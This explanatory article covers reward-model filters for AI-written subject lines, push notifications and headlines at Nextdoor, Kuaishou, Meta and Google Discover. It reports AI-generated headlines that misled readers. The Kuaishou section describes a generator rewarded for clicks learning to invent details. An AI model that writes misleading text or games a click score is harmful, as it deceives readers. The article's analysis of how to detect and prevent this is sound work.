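# Filtering generated text with a learned reward or preference model

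## How a scoring model can stand between a text generator and its readers

Language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time, now produce many email subject lines, push notifications and headlines. A service that sends millions of these lines cannot have an editor read each one first, but it can use a second model to score them. The service then sends each line, replaces it or holds it back, according to a rule based on the score. The scoring model and the rule together form a filter. The filters discussed here are meant to stop text that looks like spam, baits people into clicking or misleads them.

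Google's Discover feed, which picks articles for users of the company's phone app, has shown the kind of AI-written headline a scoring model would need to catch: short, fluent and easy to click on, but wrong. Ars Technica warned readers in a headline not to expect console prices for Valve's Steam Machine. Google's AI replaced it with "Steam Machine price revealed", which The Decoder reported was inaccurate. Google called this a small test. In January 2026 it made AI headlines official policy in Discover, and Columbia Journalism Review found some of them plainly incorrect, including "US reverses foreign drone ban".

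### One subject line, from post to inbox

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users single posts that might interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post, so a post about chickens in Papillion, Nebraska, went out as "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT wrote another for the same post: "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in an A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups of users. The click-through rate (the share of people shown a text who click on it) for ChatGPT's line was only 56% of the rate for the original. The researchers considered the new line more informative, but it looked like a marketing phrase.

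A filter can check generated text before it reaches readers. Here ChatGPT is the generator, the model that writes the candidate text, and its line is a draft until a user sees it. A scoring model takes the draft and the post and returns a number, say 0.42. It gives the post's own opening words 1.00. The filter in this example sends the draft only if it scores higher than the opening words, so it blocks this one. The email goes out with the fallback, the text that users get when a draft fails. Here the fallback is the start of the post, but another service might use a fixed template. The reader in Papillion sees half a sentence about a petition, with no sign that a draft was blocked.

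Many filters use a fixed threshold and release only the drafts that score above it. Such a filter can block an acceptable draft (a false block) or release a bad one (a leak). With an imperfect scoring model, raising the threshold usually reduces leaks but increases false blocks.

### From comparisons to a score

The scoring model in the Papillion example is a reward model, also called a preference model, so its scores come from comparisons between texts. These comparisons can come from people who read two versions and pick one, or from clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks. Advertisers on Facebook often test several wordings of one ad with the same image and target audience. Meta took pairs of such ads and marked the wording with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one.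 The researchers also tried training a model to predict the click-through rate of single ads directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

Underneath, a reward model is usually a language model itself. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard construction: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number, r. At first that number means nothing. Training ties it to people's choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

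P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

For the Papillion email, the opening words score 1.00 and ChatGPT's line scores 0.42, a difference of 0.58. Since exp(−0.58) is 0.56, the formula gives the opening words a 1 / 1.56, or 64%, chance of winning. The scores are invented, but their difference comes from the A/B test. If equal numbers of people receive each line, the opening words get 100 clicks for every 56 for ChatGPT's line, and 100 out of 156 is 64%.

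Suppose that early in training the model wrongly scores ChatGPT's line higher, at 1.00, than the opening words, at 0.70. The predicted chance that the opening words win is then σ(−0.30), or 43%. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner, here about 0.85. A small adjustment of the model's internal weights raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. By the time the opening words lead by 0.58, the loss has fallen to about 0.44. After such adjustments over thousands of pairs, the model's scores should also predict the winner between two texts from outside its training data.

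The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to both lines leaves the 64% unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no level that means "acceptable", and raw scores for different posts cannot be compared.

### Three uses of the same score

A company can use the score to train its generator before anyone uses it, as Meta did with AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifted AdLlama towards wordings with higher scores. Penalties kept it from drifting too far from its starting point or writing at length. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found a click-through rate 6.7% higher than with a version that had only learned to imitate selected ads.

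A system can use a reward model at runtime to choose among drafts or reject a draft before it reaches a reader, without changing the generator. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a critical application of reward models, separate from training.

The usual way to choose a draft is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N drafts for the same post, the reward model scores each one, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Say ChatGPT had written two more lines for the Papillion post, "Petition to allow backyard chickens in Papillion", which scores 1.30, and "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep", which scores 1.90. Best-of-3 would send the last one. The method needs no further training of the generator, but it requires N rounds of writing and scoring for every text. According to Lambert, the "Pro"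 tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Best-of-N is also called rejection sampling, which is confusing because Lambert uses that term for a training method that fine-tunes the generator on the winning drafts.

Best-of-N always sends the reader its top-scoring draft, even if every draft is poor. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe this as picking the least bad of many unacceptable options. In their experiments, the number of cases in which the winning draft was unacceptable more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

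Refusing a draft therefore takes information that ordinary comparisons lack. One remedy is to score the fallback too and require every draft to score higher, as in the Papillion example. This tests whether the draft is better than the fallback, which is often all a sender needs to know. Rho and Lee change the training data instead. Their labelers may reject every draft, and the model treats this rejection as one more option in the comparison, with its score fixed at zero. Labelers would then tend to prefer a draft with a positive score over rejecting everything.

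### History: WebGPT and LaMDA

WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, was an early example of best-of-N selection. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 human comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of them. The system then wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time. When the researchers instead used the reward model to train the generator, people preferred its answers to the original generator's only 58% of the time. The comparison was not quite even, because writing 64 answers takes far more computing power than writing one.

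Google's conversation model LaMDA filtered candidate replies for safety before ranking them by quality. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers mark replies that violated any of a list of safety objectives, and trained the model to predict those marks. LaMDA dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the predicted chance that crowdworkers would apply that word to the reply, and sent the top reply to the user. The same network wrote and scored the replies, so each score took only a few extra steps of computation.

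### What people click and what is wrong with the text

LaMDA's safety score and quality ranking measured different things, as do the engagement and defect scorers that a subject-line filter might use. An engagement scorer is a reward model trained on clicks or similar behaviour to predict which text people will click. A defect scorer predicts whether a text has a particular fault, such as clickbait or a claim that the article does not support. It can be trained on individual texts labelled faulty or not, without pairs, and the logistic function turns its raw output into a probability of fault. A score of 0.9 then means roughly a 90% chance that the text is faulty, so the filter can reject any text that scores above a fixed threshold.

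Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use separate models to score clickbait and engagement, plainly not expecting one score to cover both. They had a language model rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three named tactics for each, such as exaggeration or holding back the essential fact. One model learned from these headlines to score clickbait, and the other learned to recognise labelled devices that attract readers, without using click data. During rewriting, the clickbait score steers the wording away from clickbait, while the engagement score steers it towards those devices. Unlike a filter, both models act word by word as the headline is generated, and nothing checks the finished text.

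The Papillion drafts show what the second number adds. All the figures here are invented:

| Draft | Engagement score | Probability of clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE! | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Petition to allow backyard chickens in Papillion | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep | 1.90 | 0.95 |

If the filter considers only engagement, it sends readers the third draft. If it first removes every draft with a clickbait probability above 0.5, it sends the plain line about the petition. If all three drafts had failed that check, it would have sent the opening words of the post.

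Clicks are a flawed training signal because people click before they see what a line leads to, so the data doesn't record any disappointment that follows. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They trained on clicks, although the real goal of most ads is a purchase, because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A model that scores defects has the opposite weakness of letting dull lines through, since they have nothing wrong with them. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and people rated 70% of its replies as sensible.

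Zeng and colleagues nonetheless credit their reward model, which they trained on clicks, with reducing the risk of spam-like and misleading subject lines. This is plausible for faults that put readers off at first sight. ChatGPT's line about the chickens sounded like an advertisement and people didn't click on it, so a model trained on those clicks should learn to give such lines low scores. "Steam Machine price revealed" is a harder case because readers discover its fault only after they click, so an engagement scorer would probably rate it highly.

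## Two filters in use: email subject lines at Nextdoor and push notifications at Kuaishou

Nextdoor's 2023 filter evaluated email subject lines by clicks alone. About two years later, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, built a filter that evaluated push notifications the same way. Both companies tested their filters on live users and published the results. Nextdoor's language models are long out of date, but Kuaishou's system has the same basic parts.

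### Training labels from live emails

Nextdoor's old rule copied the first words of the post into the subject line, which was uninformative when a post began with "Hi neighbors". The engineers first asked ChatGPT to write an engaging subject line. They later changed the prompt to have it extract the most appealing part of the post instead, which kept the line closer to the author's words and made invented details less likely. ChatGPT did not always keep to the length in the prompt, so the system also cut every line at ten words, the limit that had done best in an A/B test.

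The A/B tests that compared these lines with the old ones also produced the training data. For each post, the line with the higher click-through rate won. Zeng and colleagues used a result only if the test had at least 300 sends and the winner led by at least 10%. That gave them about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line had won in 40% of them.

The 10% margin is not very strict. If, for illustration, 5% of recipients click, 300 emails bring in about 15 clicks, and a 10% lead is only one or two clicks. Chance alone easily moves a count of 15 by three or four. Some of the labels must therefore be wrong, and no scoring model could be expected to predict those.

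The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on this data. A pointwise model reads the post and one subject line, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the line is engaging. The probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. A pairwise model reads both lines together and picks the winner. At best, the pointwise model was right 66.85% of the time and the pairwise model 64.98%, and Nextdoor used the pointwise one. (The two papers on the system disagree about what was underneath. The first names "ada", a small version of GPT-3. The follow-up, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, names GPT-3.5.)

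An accuracy of 66.85% is modest. The post's opening words had won 60% of the examples, so always choosing them would be right about 60% of the time if the test examples had the same mix. Training on 50,000 examples added about seven points to that. Without such training, gpt-3.5-turbo picked the winner only 42.5% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen ChatGPT's line. It may have tended to choose the polished phrasing that Nextdoor's users did not like.

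Scoring models have improved a good deal since then. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used randomised headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, which of two headlines readers would click, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on the clicks from earlier tests, its accuracy rose to 86.5%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, asked once and without that training, reached 72.1%. A trained model less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-8B also beat Opus 5.5, with 83.2%.

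These figures can't be compared directly with Nextdoor's. Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair from each experiment, and only if the gap in clicks was unlikely to be due to chance, so their labels are much cleaner. But in both sets of results, a general-purpose model's judgment of a headline is a poor substitute for records of what people clicked.

### What the filter approved

As in the Papillion example, Nextdoor's filter approved ChatGPT's line only if that line scored higher than the post's opening words. Of the ChatGPT lines it approved, 67% were better (a precision of 0.67), meaning only that more people clicked. It approved only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that were better (a recall of 0.37).

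Take 1,000 ChatGPT lines and assume that 400 of them would beat the opening words. The two rates then give roughly these counts:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's line is truly better | 148 | 252 |
| The opening words are better | 73 | 527 |

The assumed 40% is the share in the full dataset, and the share among the test examples may have differed slightly. The difference can't have been large, because the counts in the table imply an accuracy of 67.5%, close to the reported 66.85%. The share in daily use is harder to estimate because the dataset left out posts where the two subject lines performed similarly.

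On these numbers, the filter sends 221 ChatGPT lines and falls back on the opening words for the other 779. It rejects 252 lines that would have done better, well over half of the good ones. Each wrong rejection lost a few potential clicks but left nobody worse off than before, because the fallback was a subject line that Nextdoor had been sending for years. The 73 wrong approvals did more direct harm to engagement, because each replaced a line that people would have clicked more.

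### Results with live users

Nextdoor's main measure was sessions, or visits to the service. Compared with the old rule, subject lines that ChatGPT wrote lowered sessions by 6.5%, and lines it extracted from the post lowered them by 2.8%. When the reward model chose between the extracted line and the post's opening words, sessions rose by 1%. Weekly active users also rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%, and Nextdoor deployed the system for nearly 85 million users.

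The reward model turned a 2.8% loss in sessions into a 1% gain, an improvement of 3.8 points. A filter that blocked every draft would have achieved 2.8 of those points, because all readers would have received the old subject lines and sessions would not have changed. Only the remaining point, from zero to +1%, shows that the model could tell better subject lines from worse ones.

Nextdoor also tried generated text in push notifications without a reward model, according to the follow-up paper. In the first test, GPT-3.5 summarised each post, and people opened the notifications only 87.89% as often as ones made from the author's opening words. The team then tried three other ways of writing the body. The open rate was 94.09% of the original level with text extracted from the post, 92.68% with a first-person summary, and 86.26% with a question. A third round, with extracted subject lines as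 well, did no better, and no version matched the original's open rate.

Some of these notifications were also wrong or badly missed the point. A post titled "Frisco/Prosper Scanner" became "Pond Discovery: Frisco", and one about a sheriff's office increasing its presence to reduce crime became "Safe Community Initiative". Questions came last in both later rounds, which fits Jung and An's finding that Upworthy headlines with a question mark tended to lose. The untrained Qwen3-8B still tended to choose those headlines.

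### More drafts and a better generator

The deployed filter was a best-of-2, with the post's opening words always one of the two candidates. Having ChatGPT write more lines for each post raised the winning reward model score, which was 1.42 times as high with N = 5, but brought no gain over best-of-2 in a live test. On its business website, Nextdoor (2024) nonetheless described the technique as a choice among "a few different variations" of the same content.

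Zeng and colleagues attribute the missing gain to noise connected with caching. To save money and stay within OpenAI's request limits, the system cached and reused its results, and an average post went out about 600 times. They don't explain much further, but caching could hurt because when the reward model overrates one draft, hundreds of people receive it, instead of the mistake being diluted among other choices. A simpler possible explanation is that the more drafts an imperfect model compares, the more likely it is to pick the winner because of a scoring error.

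Nextdoor also tried to improve the generator by fine-tuning it, but it mostly learned to copy. Its subject lines were preferred 84.29% of the time, but 72.11% of those preferred lines were identical to the post's opening words. About 61% of everything it wrote was therefore text that the old rule would have produced without a generator.

To keep the reward model up to date, Nextdoor continued to send the opening words to one small group of users and ChatGPT's subject lines to another, and checked every day how well the model predicted which would get more clicks. It retrained the model on the new data whenever accuracy fell by 10%. That is late, because the model starts at 66.85% accuracy and losing a tenth of that leaves about 60%, which is no better than always choosing the opening words.

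### Did Nextdoor's filter stop clickbait?

Zeng and colleagues call their reward model a "second guardrail" against spam-like and clickbait lines, but they never measured whether it stops them. They give no rate of clickbait or false lines, either among ChatGPT's drafts or among the lines the filter approved.

The prompts give some reason for doubt. Nextdoor asked ChatGPT for lines that arouse "curiosity" and for phrases that break off before the end, which is close to asking for clickbait. The reward model received the full post along with the subject line, so it had the information needed to detect a false claim. But Nextdoor prompted it to judge only whether the line was engaging, and its training labels recorded only which line won more clicks. Training therefore rewarded it for checking the subject line against the post only when a mismatch happened to put people off.

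One of the subject lines the model approved was "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car". The line is ungrammatical and uses somebody's private trouble to get strangers to open an email. A human editor looking for clickbait would probably have rejected it, but training on clicks favors such a line because many people would want to know what happened.

In the follow-up, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the push notifications failed because a good summary may tell readers all they need, leaving them no reason to open the notification. They also suspect that readers disliked the change of voice, as when a parent's complaint about "my kids" became a report on a neighbour's kids. If they are right about the summaries, a line can lose clicks by being informative, and a model trained on clicks will learn to score informative lines lower. The Papillion email may be an example. Its original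 subject line stopped at "to try and get", just before the chickens, and perhaps people clicked to find out what the petition was for.

The filter almost certainly did reduce the number of invented subject lines, because on the counts above it replaced 78% of ChatGPT's lines with the author's own words. We don't know whether the 22% it accepted were invented less often than the ones it rejected. Nextdoor could have found out by having people label a few hundred of each.

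### PushGen: push notifications at Kuaishou

Kuaishou sends push notifications about public videos, which can include videos from creators the user doesn't follow. Its staff can write only a few thousand notifications a day, far too few for the number of videos. By mid-2025 the company was using DeepSeek V3, a very large language model, to write them with the help of retrieved material. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced most of that text.

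PushGen first uses a vision-language model to write a detailed description of the video from its frames, speech transcript, title and category. A second, fairly small language model uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. The reward model then compares these drafts with the DeepSeek notification for the same video. A draft replaces the DeepSeek text only if it wins the comparison.

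The pairwise reward model reads two notifications together and gives the probability that the first will have the higher click-through rate. It is built on BERT, an older type of language model that is better suited to classifying text than writing it. It has 324 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with DeepSeek V3's 671 billion. To collect training data, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which did better.

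The team sorted its test pairs into four equal groups by the gap between the two click-through rates. The model picked the notification with the higher rate in 70.03% of the closest pairs, 71.02% and 74.05% of pairs in the middle groups, and 79.24% of pairs with the widest gap. Its overall accuracy was 73.58%. This pattern suits a filter because the model errs most often where a wrong choice loses the fewest clicks. A BERT model about twice as large scored slightly higher on the stored pairs, at 73.77%, but did worse with live traffic, so Kuaishou kept the smaller model.

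In a live test over several days, PushGen replaced 85.2% of the machine-written notifications, counted by sends, and the click-through rate on those notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those that people wrote, it rose by 4.026%. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%. Bie and colleagues don't report how often the notifications contained clickbait or false claims, either before or after the change.

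Kuaishou's 14% may partly reflect a change to the generator, which the company had fine-tuned on more than 70,000 earlier notifications that had done well. Before this training, the reward model ranked a new draft above the existing notification for 44% of videos. Afterwards it did so for 83%. Nextdoor's filter probably approved around a fifth of drafts, so the two reward models were filtering very different material. The drafts were also competing with different text, which was written by a neighbour at Nextdoor and by another machine at Kuaishou.

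The criteria for selecting those 70,000 notifications gave modest protection against clickbait. Each notification needed a click-through rate above 0.6%, with fewer than 40% of the resulting views short, more than half long, and fewer than 1% of users reacting with dislike. But these criteria applied only to the generator's training examples, and the reward model, which makes the final choice, was trained only on click-through rates.

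### Why Kuaishou held back from reinforcement learning

Kuaishou's team also explored several ways to train the generator with the reward model by reinforcement learning, as Meta did with its advertisements, but decided against using them for now. Particular details, such as the name of a pop idol or a specific number, strongly affect clicks, so a generator rewarded for clicks may learn to add such details even when they are not in the video. Bie and colleagues call invented details unacceptable in push notifications. This judgement comes from experience, and they do not report how often the generator invented details.

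Choosing among finished drafts is safer because the generator has not learned to maximize the score, but the problem remains. PushGen's reward model receives only the two notifications, not the video or its description. If one draft names a singer who does not appear in the video, the reward model cannot detect the error, and the name will probably raise that draft's score. Kuaishou does give its generator a written description of the video, which should make such errors rarer. The team plans to add checks on the legality of the content, but the published system has no separate model to detect false claims.

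Nextdoor's reward model took the post as input, which in principle makes it the better design for catching misleading text. But the boyfriend line suggests that access to the post helps little if the training labels are only clicks. Kuaishou recognizes the limits of clicks in a separate task, choosing which video to push. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that clicks "primarily reflect initial interest rather than content value or satisfaction", and they train their model on further feedback from users.

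### Pointwise or pairwise?

Nextdoor and Kuaishou each tried a reward model that scores drafts separately (pointwise) and one that compares them, and they reached opposite conclusions. Nextdoor got slightly better accuracy from the pointwise model, while Kuaishou dropped it as unsuitable. Much of the disagreement arises because the two companies used the pointwise model to predict different things.

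Kuaishou wanted its model to estimate a notification's click-through rate. That rate depends on the wording, but also on how popular the creator is, how good the video is and whether the topic suits the audience. A dull notification about a famous singer may get more clicks than a clever one about an unknown cook, and a model trained on the raw rates will learn that the dull wording was good. Comparing two notifications for the same video removes this problem because the creator, video quality and topic are the same for both.

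Nextdoor's pointwise model took one subject line at a time as input, but its training labels came from pairwise comparisons between lines for the same post. A "Yes" label meant that the line had beaten the other line for that post, however popular the post was.

Jung and An tested something close to this difference. One of their models scores each headline separately, but its training formula gives every article an allowance for its own appeal:

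predicted click rate = σ(a + h)

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section, a is the article's appeal and h is the headline's score. If 1% of readers click on one article and 3% click on another when h is zero, a headline with h = 0.2 raises those rates to about 1.2% and 3.6%. The headline's score is the same in both cases, and a accounts for the difference between the articles. A model trained this way picked the winner in 87.4% of pairs. The best alternative tested, which was trained on all the headlines for an article together, reached 86.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

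So the choice between a pointwise and a pairwise model probably matters less than whether the training data compares different wordings of the same content. The other differences are mostly practical. A pointwise model runs once per draft, so five drafts take five runs. A pairwise model takes ten runs to compare every pair of drafts, or five to compare each draft with the fallback. Its result may also change when the two texts are swapped, so Jung and An ran their pairwise model in both orders and combined the results.

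## Deciding what counts as spam-like, clickbait or misleading

People would need to agree on what makes a line bad before they could count the bad lines that got past Nextdoor's or Kuaishou's filter. A defect scorer depends on the same agreement because it learns from people's labels.

A subject line can be spam-like, clickbait or misleading without being the other two. A spam-like line has the tone of bulk advertising or a scam, and complaints from recipients are the best evidence of it. Clickbait withholds or exaggerates something so that people will click to find out more. A misleading line leads an ordinary reader to believe something that its source does not support, so judging whether a line is misleading requires checking the source.

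### Spam-like lines and Gmail's complaint limits

ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" is mildly spam-like. It is accurate and hides nothing, but it is a slogan with an exclamation mark in an email that was supposed to pass on a neighbour's post. Google's *Email sender guidelines*, which apply to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, give stronger examples in the sender names they tell companies not to use, such as "URGENT REQUEST", "Last chance" and "TIME IS RUNNING OUT (SALE)". People who label subject lines can look for the same capitals and false urgency.

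Opinions about tone differ, so Gmail also measures how recipients react. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* define the spam rate as the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam by hand. Senders should keep this rate below 0.10% and never let it reach 0.30%. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a rate above 0.1% makes it harder for a bulk sender's mail to reach the inbox. A bulk sender is one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

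Gmail's tools now warn senders whose spam rate exceeds 0.1%, according to emailexpert's *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*. The article adds that the rate is misleadingly low for senders whose mail already goes to the spam folder, because recipients can't report that mail again.

Complaints are too rare to use for labelling a single subject line. The 0.1% limit is one complaint per 1,000 emails, and an average Nextdoor post went out about 600 times. A line that drew complaints at three times the limit would get only about two, and one of those might come from somebody who was tired of the emails in general. Complaints are more useful for comparing styles of subject line over many posts. With 10,000 emails in each style, a rate of 0.1% gives about 10 complaints and a rate of 0.3% gives about 30. A company still needs people to judge the tone of single lines,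 and it can use the complaint figures to check whether those people agree with its recipients.

### What clickbait holds back

Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "I saved you a click"), define clickbait narrowly as headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious. Labellers can't see a writer's intentions, so they judge only whether the text omits something that readers would not know from context, and whether the gap would entice readers to click.

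Context can determine which of two nearly identical headlines is clickbait. In June 2020, "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus during the PGA Tour tournament" was not clickbait, because the first case at the tournament was news whoever the golfer was. By November, matches were going ahead despite infections, so a headline that reported only that "a Real Madrid player" had tested positive left out the player's name, which readers wanted to know.

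The narrow rule also separates clickbait from sensational and misleading headlines. A headline in which an actress calls her boyfriend a thief is sensational, but it is not clickbait because it tells the whole story. A headline that invites readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate in Argentina is clickbait because it leaves out the rate, although it isn't misleading, since the article gives the rate as promised.

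Nextdoor's own fallback for the Papillion post is probably clickbait under the working rule, which ignores intent. The line, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", breaks off just before the main fact, though nobody wrote it to tease readers. A company that labels only its generated lines would miss this problem.

Aperstein and colleagues use a broader definition that includes exaggeration. They argue that clickbait and honest attempts to attract readers differ "in degree rather than kind", since both use the same devices. Their rubric lists ten devices and pairs a legitimate use of each with an excessive one. Four of the pairs, in simpler words, are:

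| Device | Legitimate use | Clickbait use |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Leaves out some details but keeps the main fact | Withholds an essential fact to force a click |
| Emphasis | Uses wording as strong as the event deserves | Overstates importance or certainty beyond what the article supports |
| Addressing the reader | Hints at why the story matters to the reader | Urges the reader outright to click |
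| Question | Raises a real uncertainty | Assumes something false or inflates the stakes |

The pairs stop labellers from rejecting every question or every strong adjective, but words such as "essential" still leave a lot to judgement. The devices are also hard to tell apart, even in the paper's own examples. When the researchers asked a language model to exaggerate a headline about a lawsuit over North Carolina's bathroom law, it wrote "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law", which mainly withholds information. When they asked it to withhold information about the US debt limit, it wrote of a "shocking delay", which is mainly exaggeration. The researchers labelled each headline with the device they had asked for, and used those labels to train the model that recognises the devices. They trained their clickbait scorer only on whether a headline was clickbait.

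### A grade or a yes-or-no label

If clickbait is a matter of degree, labellers could grade each line. Webis, a German research group, collected grades for 38,517 Twitter posts by 27 large US news publishers. Five crowdworkers rated each post as not clickbait (0), slightly (0.33), considerably (0.66) or heavily clickbait (1). *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes a competition to predict the average rating, which drew 13 clickbait detectors. Researchers who needed two classes, as in *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017), counted an average of 0.5 or more as clickbait.

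With grades, a company can decide later how much clickbait to tolerate without relabelling everything. But an average can hide how much the labellers disagreed. Ratings of 0.33, 0.33, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.66 average 0.53, and so do ratings of 0, 0, 0.66, 1 and 1. In the first case everyone found the post somewhat annoying, while in the second they disagreed sharply. The first post is also so close to the cutoff that if one person had chosen 0.33 instead of 0.66, its average would have been 0.46 and it would no longer count as clickbait.

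One argument for a yes-or-no label is that a filter must either send a draft or block it. Another is that labellers seem to agree more when they have an exact rule. Mordecki and two others labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news outlets, and their agreement was 0.825 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier yes-or-no labelling scored between 0.36 and 0.73. Some of the improvement probably came from the labellers rather than the rule, because two of the three had helped write the paper and all three had discussed their disagreements on a trial batch of 100. Crowdworkers with a page of instructions would presumably agree less.

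Google's *Clickbait ads* policy is a yes-or-no rule in commercial use. It bans ads with phrases such as "Click here to find out" and "You won't believe what happened", or anything similar, so the Papillion draft "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep" would fail. A list of phrases is easy to apply and to explain to an advertiser, but a language model can avoid every listed phrase and still write an ad that leaves out what the neighbors want to keep.

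A good compromise is to give several labellers a written yes-or-no rule and keep every vote, as Mordecki and colleagues did. The share of "yes" votes then serves as a grade, and "three of five people said this breaks the rule" is easier to interpret than an average of 0.53.

### Google Discover and the need to read the article

People can often recognise clickbait, but not a false claim, from the line alone. In late 2025, Google's Discover feed put the AI headline "Steam Machine price revealed" on an Ars Technica article. The headline looks like ordinary news, but Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* pointed out that Valve had not announced a price in that article or anywhere else. The headline is also clickbait, because it advertises a price without giving it.

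The headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" is sober and appears to tell the whole story. Yet the PCMag article it promoted reported the opposite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). A filter that checked only for tone and missing information would have let the headline through.

The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* gives a less clear-cut example, "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". The original headline reported that one AMD graphics card was outselling Nvidia's entire RTX 50 series at a single German retailer. The shortened headline is true of that shop's sales, but many readers will take it to mean that the card is faster or that it sells better everywhere. Labellers should therefore consider what a reader would come to believe, as well as whether the wording is defensible.

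Google has defended the feature, telling The Verge that the AI headlines perform "well for user satisfaction", as Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who reads a false headline, such as one saying the US has reversed its drone ban, and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied.

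Google also argues that these are titles for "trending topics" rather than individual articles. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that the AI combines details from several outlets into one title. Tapping the title opens an AI summary, while tapping the large picture opens the article of whichever outlet comes first. Labellers therefore need to know which text counts as the source. If a title summarises twelve articles, they should in principle check all twelve. But the reader may well open only one, so a stricter and simpler rule is that the title must also be true to the article it leads to. "Steam Machine price revealed" fails both tests because no price existed.

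Publishers on Discover must follow rules that some of Google's own headlines would break. Google's *Discover content policies* forbid previews that attract readers "by promising details which aren't reflected in the underlying content". Google has enforced this rule, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issues Manual Actions Over Google Discover Policy Violations* quotes a report that seven publishers received notices in one day, all over catchy headlines. On 5 February 2026, about two weeks after defending its AI headlines, Google (2026) announced an update to reduce clickbait and sensational content in Discover. In October, it told website owners that a person must check all AI-written text before publication, including page titles, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*.

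Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations* reproduces Google's revised advice to publishers, which uses "clickbait" for misleading details, exaggerated details and the withholding of crucial information. Grouping these is reasonable in advice to writers, who should avoid all three, but it would make a poor training label because a scoring model needs the article to detect misleading details and can often detect withheld information without it.

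### The US rule on deceptive subject headings

In the United States, misleading subject lines in commercial email can also be illegal under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 (U.S. Code, *Other protections for users of commercial electronic mail*). A sender breaks the law if it knows, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knows, that the subject heading would be likely to mislead a recipient acting reasonably about a "material fact" concerning the message's contents. In its general policy on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a point as material if it is likely to affect what a consumer does or decides about a product.

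The law does not regulate an irritating tone. Ordinary clickbait will often be legal too, since a reader who can see that something is missing does not necessarily believe anything false. But under the FTC's policy, leaving out a fact can count as deception.

In its guide for businesses, the FTC puts the rule more simply: the subject line "must accurately reflect the content of the message". The penalty is up to $53,088 for each email, so a misleading line sent to 600 people could in theory cost a company almost $32 million. Under the guide, email that promotes content on a commercial website counts as commercial, so a company should not assume that an email about a neighbour's post is exempt. This rule does not cover push notifications or headlines.

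The part about knowledge could matter to a company that uses a filter. If a defect scorer flags a subject line as false and the company sends it anyway, the stored score might help show that the company knew the line was false.

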